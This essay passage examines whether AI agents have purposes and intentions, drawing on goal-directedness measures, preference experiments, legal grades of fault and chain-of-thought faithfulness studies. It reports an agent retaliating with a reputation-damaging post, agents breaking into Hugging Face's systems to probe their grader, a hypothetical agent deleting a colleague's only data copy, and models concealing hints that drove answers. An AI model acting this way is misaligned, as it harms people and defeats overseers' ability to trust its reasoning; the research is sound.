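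The mouse should go right. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left once it has had enough trials to learn the change. It will also change sides if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it aimed for. A mouse that had a habit of turning right would keep turning right in both cases.

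The same method can separate what the mouse wants as an end from what it wants only as a means. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it kept adapting, its position would be one of the things that Kenton and colleagues say an agent cares about "for their own sake". This is perhaps the closest the technical literature comes to describing a purpose, though caring here is only a pattern of adaptation.

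Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a score, and the training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Kenton and colleagues count this training process as an agent but generally not the finished program, which no longer adapts.

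A language-model agent's weights are fixed, but unlike most finished programs, it can read that a command now does something different and change its plan within the same session. Rathbun did roughly this when the automatic checks rejected its first version of the code.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea that goals are useful for prediction. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The observer assumes that the system tends to choose actions that serve the goal, to an adjustable degree, and that its choices are otherwise as random as possible. The measure can therefore also be applied to agents that pursue a goal imperfectly.

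In their example, the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can smell which. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone guessing at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and the natural logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.69. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8, and its average score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

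The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69 and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure shows how strongly the behaviour depends on the goal, not whether the mouse likes cheese.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach by accident. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four in a small simulated world with a cliff, the best strategy's score fell because more strategies would have done well anyway. They advise treating the measure as the amount of evidence for goal-directedness. The score also depends on which goal is chosen. Any system whose output is fully determined by its input gets the maximum score if the "goal" is to produce exactly the output it produces, so we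 would learn little from scoring a language model on its own text.

### Five systems compared

The accounts give quite different verdicts on familiar examples. Some of the entries below are judgement calls.

| System | Keeps itself in existence | Gives a damn | Feels pleasure or pain | Adapts when its actions have new effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Only together with its designers |
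| Bacterium | Yes | No | Probably not | To some changes |
| Chess program | No | No | No | Only if it receives the new rules |
| Language-model agent | No | Doubtful | No accepted test | Yes, if it learns of them |
| Company | Arguably | Perhaps through its staff | No, though its staff do | Yes |

The measure of goal-directedness does not distinguish between the five, since each would score well on a suitably chosen goal. If a room is cold half the time and warm the other half, a thermostat that always switches correctly scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse.

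The bacterium has something at stake but adapts only within narrow limits, while the language-model agent adapts very widely and apparently has nothing at stake. Nobody blames a bacterium, so having something at stake cannot be enough for responsibility. People do hold companies responsible, which suggests that a thing may not need to feel pleasure and pain itself to be responsible. But a company's purposes may come from the people in it, who can care about what it does. Rosenbloom wonders whether companies lack true purposes, having only the goal of profit, and whether their rights should be more limited for that reason.

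### Rosenbloom's verdict on language models

Rosenbloom concluded in June 2023 that a language model has no purposes because nothing truly matters to it. In his analysis, its only explicit goal is to produce the most probable next word. When a user asks it to plan a holiday, the plan is only an implicit goal, which means that words in the input lead to behaviour people can interpret as aimed at something. Whether the model pursues such a goal rationally is, he writes, "more a matter of chance".

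He limited this analysis to basic models, without reinforcement learning or other additions, which he said might significantly change the result. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train agents, rewarding them for finishing tasks. A model trained this way no longer simply produces the most probable continuation of a text, so the claim about its one explicit goal is out of date. The claim that nothing matters to it is harder to reject. Training that makes successful actions more likely could give a model lasting aims in the functional sense without making it feel anything about them, and it gives the model no body to maintain.

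### Do language models have stable preferences?

If language models had no aims beyond those in their instructions, we might expect their stated preferences to be haphazard. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

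They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that represents how much the model values it. Because the answers varied, they treated each utility as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The predicted probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If the fraction in brackets is 1, it should choose x about 84% of the time.

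The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a preference cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. No developer would have wanted some of these preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which someone had reversed the models' preferences, although the experiment provided no evidence that they would resist such a change.

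This is evidence that the answers aren't haphazard, but much weaker evidence that the outcomes matter to the models. Mazeika and colleagues suspect different models' values become more alike because the models learn from overlapping text. A model might have learned a consistent ranking from that text without any tendency to act on it.

A model's choices may also reflect more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the assumption that a model has a single ranking and that cycles in its choices are random noise. Under that assumption, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. All the models in the study broke this rule significantly, and no single ranking with random noise could account for the violations. The result held when the researchers kept the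 wording and order of the options fixed. Several rankings fit the choices better, perhaps because a model can take on several characters. But Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that people's choices can also be inconsistent in systematic ways, so having more than one ranking does not show that a model has no preferences.

A more direct test is whether a model works harder for what it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven newer models had consistent preferences. Rankings fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving lives in a particular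 country. Other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| What the researchers varied | How often judges preferred the first version | Clear improvements, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

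The models could do better work, because they did so when the instructions urged them to. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent preferences in forced choices should not count as evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. This seems right for the tasks they studied, but the results are weaker evidence against such motivation than they might appear. A conscientious human translator might also do equally good work for a favourite charity and for one she cared less about, and the study had no human comparison group. The models may also have treated the competition as fictional. They did produce worse work when winning would fund something plainly harmful, and judges preferred those entries only 40.5% of the time. Training against harmful requests may explain this just as well as an aim of the model's own would.

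Asking models about their principles is no more reliable. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the stated principles of models from three companies with the principles that seemed to govern their choices in detailed situations. Claude stayed neutral too often to have consistent stated preferences, so the study had to exclude it from this comparison.

### Do language models pursue the goals people give them?

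A model might lack aims of its own and still be a diligent worker. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use the abilities they have for a goal that someone gives them. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful worker would take several and average them. The researchers tested separately how well the model could estimate heights, and calculated

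goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

If choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, a result of 17 cm scores 2/3. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

Most of the models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, even though they estimated heights reasonably well when that was their only task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 and left out models that reason at length before answering, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

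*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with attempts to read information about the goal from a model's internal states. The agent kept pursuing its goal when the researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and it could handle goals that were only steps towards others. But goal-like features that were irrelevant to the task could influence it. An agent that is easily distracted by such features pursues its goal less reliably than its success on ordinary tasks suggests.

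None of these experiments can show whether an aim feels urgent to a model, but a similar one could show where an agent's aim comes from. Rathbun's operator could have deleted the heading "Don't stand down" from the personality file and watched how the agent responded to its next few refusals. If the attacks had stopped, the aim of fighting back would have come more from the file than from the model.

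## Intention: aims, side effects and grades of fault

If MJ Rathbun published its post to damage Scott Shambaugh's reputation, most people would judge it more harshly than if it only wanted its code accepted and gave no thought to the damage. The post and the harm would be the same in both cases, but the agent's intention, which is the subject of the third premise, would differ. An intention here is the aim someone acts to achieve, as distinct from effects they merely foresee.

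### How intention differs from belief, desire and goal

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an act is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. Suppose someone asks a woman why she is drumming her fingers. The question doesn't apply if she didn't realise she was doing it, but if she wants the waiter to notice her, it does, and her answer gives her intention. It also applies if she answers "no particular reason", just as the question of how much money somebody has in their pocket still applies when the answer is "none".

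Anscombe also pointed out that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Her example is a man who pumps poisoned water into the tank of a house. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people who live there. His arm also casts a shadow, but he isn't pumping in order to cast one.

Anscombe distinguished intention from belief by imagining a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the shopping. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. A belief should match the world, as the detective's record should, whereas a person with an intention is supposed to make the world match it, as the shopper is with his list.

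Desires resemble the shopping list too, so something else has to distinguish them from intentions. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention settles what to do. Someone may want both to go to a concert and to finish a report tonight. Once she decides on the concert, she works out how to get there, turns down other invitations and doesn't reconsider unless something important changes. Bratman thought that people need such commitments because they have too little time to keep reconsidering everything. A goal can be much looser, since someone can spend years with the goal of getting fit without settling on anything to do about it.

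An AI agent that writes a numbered plan and works through it has something that plays part of this role, though the plan isn't very firm if one discouraging remark from a user makes the agent drop it. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring agents from 0 to 4 on persistence over time, purpose, foresight, self-initiated action and coherence, then averaging the scores. The paper notes that developers can lower an agent's persistence by giving it less memory. Nobody has yet validated the scale, as the paper acknowledges, and it describes a system in general, so an agent with a high score might still destroy a particular file by accident.

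### Ends, means and side effects

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The money is his end, burning the garage is his means, and the loss of the car is a side effect that he foresees. Bratman suggested that we can tell side effects from ends and means by asking which problems the person would go on to solve. Bob will try again if the garage doesn't catch fire, but he won't go back to destroy the car if it survives.

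Suppose a company asks an AI agent to build a program, but the disk is full. The agent deletes a folder belonging to a colleague, Maria, which holds the only copy of her survey data, and then finishes the job. The finished program is its end and free space is its means. If it foresaw that Maria would lose her data, that loss is a side effect. We would expect the agent to delete more files if the first deletion freed too little space, but not to try to destroy another copy of the data if it learned that Maria had one at home.

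Lawyers call intent direct when it covers a person's ends and means, and indirect when it covers side effects the person considers almost certain. Ward and colleagues borrow an example from the researcher Hal Ashton, in which someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the plane's insurance. The bomber may not want anyone to die, but few people would accept this as a defence to murder.

### The four grades of fault

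The criminal law also punishes people for some harms that they did not intend. The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, and many states have adopted parts of it. For a harmful result, the Code distinguishes four grades of fault:

- **Purpose:** causing the result is the person's conscious object.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
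- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result.
- **Negligence:** the person should be aware of such a risk but is not.

Recklessness and negligence also require conduct that departs grossly from what is expected of a law-abiding or reasonable person. Maria's loss could fall under any of the four grades, depending on what was true of the agent when it deleted her folder.

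The agent acted with purpose if it deleted the folder so that Maria would lose her data. Acting with purpose does not require malice. Its operator might have told it to keep Maria's report from coming out first, in which case her loss would be a means to that end. The agent would have to represent the loss as a result of deleting the folder and delete the folder for that reason. It would probably also look for other copies of the data.

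The agent acted with knowledge if it only wanted the space but was practically certain that no other copy existed. The folder might have contained a note to that effect, but the note's presence in the model's input would not be enough, because a model can overlook a sentence in a long input. The information would have to work as a belief, so that, for instance, the agent would have made a copy first if it had been instructed to preserve irreplaceable data.

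Recklessness requires less certainty. The agent might have recognised a real chance that the data had no backup, but deleted the folder without checking, even though it could have checked with one command. Whether the risk was justifiable depends on what was at stake. Keeping a hospital's server running might justify it, but saving ten minutes on a routine job would not.

If the agent never considered backups, it may have been negligent. Negligence seems the easiest grade of fault for a machine to meet because it requires no awareness of the risk, but it does require more than being unaware. A loose roof tile is unaware of risks, and nobody considers it negligent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that punishing negligence is fair only if the person was capable of taking the care they failed to take. An agent that reliably checks for backups when someone reminds it seems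 to have such a capacity. The standard of care is also uncertain. An agent can inspect thousands of files in a minute, so it may be reasonable to expect checks from it that would be too much to ask of a busy employee.

The Code's definitions of purpose and recklessness use the word "conscious". If this means felt awareness, nobody can currently show that an AI agent meets either definition. If it means only that the agent had the information and that the information guided its choice, an agent could meet both. The Code's drafters had only humans in mind, so they did not need to choose between these readings. Chiappetta and Mahari define intentionality by behaviour and explicitly not by consciousness.

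### What if the outcome were already secure?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines the difference between aims and side effects mathematically. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had that outcome been certain anyway. The definition requires the probabilities the agent assigns to the results of its actions and the agent's utility for each result.

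We first calculate the expected utility of the agent's act, a. We then take an alternative, a′, which is often simply doing nothing, and imagine that the agent chose a′ but that the outcome O turned out just as it would have under a. The agent intended to affect O if

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ with O held as it would be under a,

provided that holding nothing fixed would not already have been enough.

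Suppose the file-deleting agent gets 10 units of utility from a finished program, loses 1 from the effort of deleting, and is indifferent to Maria's data. Deleting the folder is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 units.

| What is already certain | Utility of doing nothing | Does it reach 9? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The disk has free space | 10 | Yes |
| The program gets finished | 10 | Yes |
| Maria loses her data | 0 | No |

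The agent therefore intended to free the space and finish the program, but did not intend Maria's loss. Securing both the space and Maria's loss would also give 10, but Halpern counts only the smallest sufficient set of outcomes, in order to exclude side effects. Here the space is enough by itself.

Ward and colleagues apply the same idea to means. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and run the machine. If it resists being switched off before the coffee is ready, it also intends to stay on, so a harmless goal can lead an agent to form a dangerous intention.

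Whether someone intends an outcome can depend on how finely we divide up the outcomes. In one version of the trolley problem, a man diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track to save five people, and it kills one person there. The death is a side effect, since he would have diverted the trolley even if the person were going to survive. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person. The man intends the collision but not the death if we treat them as separate outcomes, but he intends the death too if we treat them as one. Halpern accepts that intention depends on the model, and suggests treating the two as one outcome if the man cannot imagine the person surviving the collision.

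The same difficulty arises for the AI agent, which certainly intended Maria's folder to disappear from the disk. We can say that it did not intend her to lose her data only if it could separate that loss from the folder's disappearance. This matters for the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harmful acts if the good effects outweigh the harm and the agent intends the harm neither as an end nor as a means. If we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, almost any harm can be called a side effect.

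### Blame for what an agent did not intend

Halpern measures blameworthiness separately, so an agent can be to blame for a side effect. The measure starts with how much less likely the harm would have been under an alternative, and reduces the blame if that alternative was costly. Suppose Maria had a 60% chance of losing her data if the agent deleted the folder at once, and a 10% chance if it checked for backups first. The difference is 0.5. If checking costs 2 more units than deleting at once, and we choose a scale of N = 10 for how heavily costs count, the degree of blameworthiness relative to checking is

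0.5 × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.4.

With a larger N, cost is less of an excuse.

These probabilities need not be the agent's own. A drunk driver may believe that an accident is unlikely, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warning that came with a drug. Halpern would judge the doctor by the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading the warning. This standard is close to negligence in the Model Penal Code, whereas using the agent's own probabilities is closer to recklessness.

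### Comparing an agent with the best and worst it could do

An investigator usually does not know an AI agent's utilities. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, avoid the problem by looking only at how the agent's way of choosing actions, its policy, affects the probability of an outcome. Let P_max be the highest probability of the outcome that any reasonable policy could have achieved, P_min the lowest, and P_agent the probability under the agent's actual policy. The intention quotient is

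(P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

It is 1 if the agent made the outcome as likely as possible and 0 if it made the outcome as unlikely as possible. The denominator, P_max − P_min, is the scope of agency, which measures how much influence the agent had. Here are made-up figures for the loss of Maria's data at two moments, before and after the disk itself starts to fail:

| | P_min | P_agent | P_max | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
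|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk works normally | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 |
| Disk is failing | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80 |

The second quotient is higher but means very little, because the data would probably have been lost whatever the agent did. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore weight each quotient by its scope of agency, which gives (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.80) / 0.85 ≈ 0.75. In their experiment, they required a quotient of at least 0.75 and an average scope of at least 0.5 before claiming evidence of intention. The average scope here is only 0.425, so they would look at more scenarios.

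Their experiment simulates a car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. In the original scenario, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope of agency was only 0.18. They varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient rose to about 0.84 and the scope to 0.5, which they took as evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. A second driving program scored 0.14, which is evidence against intention, and a third stayed undecided at 0.53 after 100 scenarios. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, mentions that he programmed the first car to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The method therefore gave the right answer, but in a case he had built to illustrate it.

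Unlike the definition based on securing the outcome, the quotient does not separate aims from side effects within a single scenario. If deleting the folder is the surest way to free space and also the surest way to destroy Maria's data, the agent scores 1 on both. Varying the scenario could separate the aim from the side effect. If the agent leaves Maria's folder alone whenever there are enough temporary files to delete, it was probably aiming only to free space.

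### Luck, incompetence and two aims

A good definition of intention should not count a result as intended when it matches the agent's aim only by luck. In a well-known example from Roderick Chisholm, a man sets out to kill his uncle and is so agitated by the plan that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Both Halpern and Ward et al. conclude that he did not intend this death, because he had no idea who the pedestrian was and did not want to hit anyone on the way.

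The two accounts differ over lucky results that the agent wanted. Halpern's full definition of intending to bring about an outcome picks out the best result that the agent considers possible. Halpern admits that this sounds wrong for a lottery ticket, whose buyer hopes to win the jackpot but hardly intends to. Ward and colleagues think the problem is more serious. They imagine a program that recommends videos and scores best when the user falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot influence whether this happens. On Halpern's definition, the program intends the user to fall asleep, and does not intend the ordinary viewing that it works to produce. Their own definition counts an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the agent expects its choice to make a difference. If a spy signals a submarine towards a minefield but the signal never arrives, and the submarine goes there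 by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause it to go there.

The intention quotient can also be misleading, because an agent that acts at random may score well by luck. Cano Córdoba therefore claims only to find evidence of intention.

Incompetence causes different problems for the quotient. Suppose the agent mistakes Maria's folder for temporary files and deletes it. Halpern's account and that of Ward and colleagues both base intention on what the agent believed, so on either account it did not intend her loss. The quotient does not depend on beliefs and could still be high. Conversely, an agent that tries to destroy the data but is bad at it may get a low quotient. Cano Córdoba lists three reasons why an agent might fall short of the best policy for something it intends: it had too little training, it is balancing several goals, or its picture of the world is slightly wrong.

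Halpern's definition has its own difficulty with agents that choose badly. Suppose an agent deleted files when compressing them would have been better by its own values, because it reasoned poorly. Compressing was then at least as good as deleting even without any outcome being guaranteed, so comparing the two implies that the agent intended nothing. That can't be right, since it was obviously trying to free space. Halpern lets the modeller choose which alternatives to compare, and comparing deletion only with doing nothing gives the expected answer. But the result then depends on a choice that the modeller makes rather than the agent.

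The definitions do better when an act serves two aims. In Halpern's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 units to him. If either victim were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so a naive version of the definition would imply that he intends neither death. Halpern, like Ward and colleagues, solves this by considering what Louis would do if both deaths were certain anyway. He would then have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends both. If only Rufus's death were worth anything to him, making that death certain would be enough to remove his reason to act, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

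### Intention without purposes

Halpern's definition and that of Ward and colleagues both capture direct intent, which corresponds roughly to purpose in the Model Penal Code. Neither covers knowledge, the second grade, so they would not by themselves support a case against the bomber of the insured plane. They also leave out much of what Bratman meant by commitment. Ward and colleagues claim to include commitment because they define the intention with which an agent chooses a whole policy. But a policy already fixes what to do in every situation, so the agent never has to resist reconsidering anything.

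None of the formal accounts requires that anything matter to the agent. A utility function is only a ranking with numbers attached, and the intention quotient does not even require a utility function. The thermostat of a reliable heating system, for example, scores 1 for reaching a warm room. So the formulas alone cannot show that a system is the kind of thing that has intentions. Ward and colleagues say something similar about their own account, which assumes that the system can adapt well to changes in its surroundings.

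An AI agent could therefore satisfy the third premise in this formal sense without satisfying the second. Rosenbloom would not call this intent, because he reserves the word for self-aware agents with aims that matter to them. But if an agent deletes Maria's data so that she will lose it, then searches for her backups, its choices depend on her loss just as a human saboteur's would. Someone who denies that the agent intends the loss has to explain what caring would add to the intention, beyond affecting how much blame the agent deserves.

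## What counts as evidence that an AI agent acted with intent

Suppose Maria's company wants to know why its AI agent deleted the folder with her survey data. Investigators can rerun the agent under different conditions, look at how it dealt with obstacles, ask it for its reasons, read what it wrote before acting, and examine the model's internal states. Each kind of evidence can mislead, and some are better evidence of what the agent wanted than of what it knew.

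### Changing the situation

Investigators can often put an AI agent back in the same situation to see whether it does the same thing again, which no court can do with a human defendant. They can restore the files and instructions and run the same model. They can also change one fact at a time, as Cano Córdoba did with his simulated car.

In Maria's case, they could add enough temporary files that deleting them would free the space, or mention a second copy on a shared drive, and see whether the agent leaves her data alone.

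Reruns can distinguish purpose from the lower grades of fault, but they often cannot distinguish knowledge from negligence. Suppose the folder contained a note saying that no other copy existed, and the agent deletes the folder just as readily when investigators remove the note. The agent may never have taken in the note, or it may have done so and the loss made no difference to its choice. The reruns cannot settle which, because an agent that is indifferent to a side effect will behave the same whether or not it foresees it.

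A single rerun proves little, because a model's output usually varies between runs. If the agent deletes the folder in only 3 of 100 exact reruns, its usual tendencies are a poor guide to what happened in the incident. A small change of wording can also alter a model's behaviour for irrelevant reasons, so investigators should test some changes that ought to make no difference. The supplier may also have updated or withdrawn the model since the incident.

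### Persistence past obstacles

Persistence is better evidence of an aim when the agent changes its means but keeps the same end. William James pointed out in 1890 that iron filings move towards a magnet about as directly as Romeo moves towards Juliet. If a card is in the way, the filings stay pressed against it, but Romeo will find a way round a wall. When an agent cannot delete Maria's folder, looking for an account with the right permissions is therefore better evidence of an aim than issuing the same failing command forty times.

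But the persistence may come from the software around the model. Some agent programs keep calling the model until the automatic checks pass, even if the model would have stopped at the first error. Training that rewards finished tasks may also make an agent persistent at almost anything, in which case its persistence doesn't show that this particular result mattered to it.

Persistence may also not show which goal the agent was pursuing. An agent might repeatedly try to delete the folder because it wanted to free up space or because it wanted to harm Maria. A better test would protect her folder and leave other large files unprotected, to see whether the agent deletes those instead. Giving up easily doesn't rule out intention, since a burglar who runs away when a dog barks still intended to steal.

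### Stated reasons and written reasoning

Most people would begin by asking the agent why it acted as it did. The answer comes from a model that rereads the record of what happened and writes an account of it. If the operator has switched models since then, as MJ Rathbun's operator sometimes did, the account may come from a model that took no part in the act. The wording of the question can also affect the answer, because models tend to go along with what users suggest, and "Why did you destroy Maria's data?" suggests that the agent meant to.

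Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is more promising as evidence because it may have helped to produce the act. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning had led models to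 exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. The size of the model made little difference. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

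| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models most often acknowledged the hints that involved breaking rules, which is somewhat reassuring because these are closest to what an investigator would be looking for. But Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the one about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in his study and only 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that the model may also have changed and that his criterion for counting a hint as acknowledged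 was broader. Even within his study, a second automated procedure put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%, so there is no single figure for how often models disclose what influenced them.

The final reply is less informative than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the reasoning and the reply for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply. They appeared only in the reply in 0.5% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did not mention the hint in any of 819 replies, though it usually did in its reasoning.

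This may not be the concealment it looks like, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a model could do that without explaining its choice. Young hypothesizes that the gap results from training that rewards only the final answer, rather than from intentional deception. Searching for keywords is also crude, because a word such as "source" or "evaluation" can appear for unrelated reasons.

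Planted hints are an artificial test, but similar problems occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that, on ordinary questions, models sometimes give the same answer to a question and its reverse, with different reasoning each time. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

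Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think these experiments make written reasoning look worse than it is. An explanation can be incomplete without being false. A woman explaining why she took a job may describe the work and the pay but leave out that a friend's praise of the company made her apply. To test whether reasoning that omitted a hint still mattered, Zaman and Srivastava replaced it with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning counted as faithful by this test or another. They also found that an unmentioned hint can work partly through the written reasoning. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for the professor's answer, which might then lead it to choose that answer.

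Their case is weaker when it relies on repeated attempts. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90%, and they take the increase over a single attempt as a sign that single attempts were merely incomplete. But even if each attempt has only a 10% chance of mentioning a hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. An investigator usually has only one record of what the agent wrote before it acted. Extra attempts also made little difference when the hints were hidden in the question's data.

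These studies suggest that investigators should give more weight to what an agent wrote than to what it left out. If the agent wrote "this is her only copy, but I need the space" before deleting the folder, that is good evidence that it had the information. The evidence is stronger if the agent acted differently in reruns where investigators changed that sentence. If the agent wrote nothing about other copies, it may still have used the information.

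Investigators have used such records to infer motives. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that the main motive seemed to be to learn how the program scoring the agents' tests worked, rather than to steal the answers.

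### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers that a model computes as it works. They often use a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from those numbers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question. They compared the probes with another language model, which read the reasoning written so far and judged whether that reasoning had reached an answer.

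On easier questions, which mostly required recall, the probe could often predict the answer long before the reader could find one in the text, which continued as though the model were still deciding. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader gained accuracy at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch, with 0 meaning that the rates were the same. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227.

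They call the mismatched reasoning "performative", but not all of the written hesitation was. Passages in which a model backtracked or wrote that it had realised something occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe also showed a large change in the expected answer.

A similar probe might show that an agent had settled on deleting Maria's folder before it wrote out the arguments for and against. The written deliberation would then be poor evidence of why it acted. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. To show that an internal state guided the deletion, researchers would have to alter that state and see whether the agent still deleted the folder.

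An intention to harm someone is also much harder to detect than a choice between four letters. A probe must be trained on examples, and nobody has a collection of cases in which we know whether an agent intended harm. If researchers staged the examples, the probe might only learn to detect threatening language. Outside investigators may not have access to a commercial model's internal states.

### A score for functional intentionality

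The scale that Chiappetta and Mahari propose combines several kinds of behavioural evidence. They call it the Functional Intentionality Test, and it requires no access to the inside of the model. Evaluators would give the agent planning problems, tasks that require several tools, and interruptions or distractions, and then score it on the five components:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 2 | Score of 4 |
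|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only reacts | Keeps a goal for a short time or in one context | Keeps its goals across different contexts |
| Foresight | Anticipates nothing | Identifies direct results | Reliably compares several possible futures |
| Volition | Acts only when prompted | Starts simple subtasks itself | Directs itself across different contexts |
| Temporal commitment | Abandons tasks at once | Reliably continues tasks of medium length | Continues despite hostile interference |
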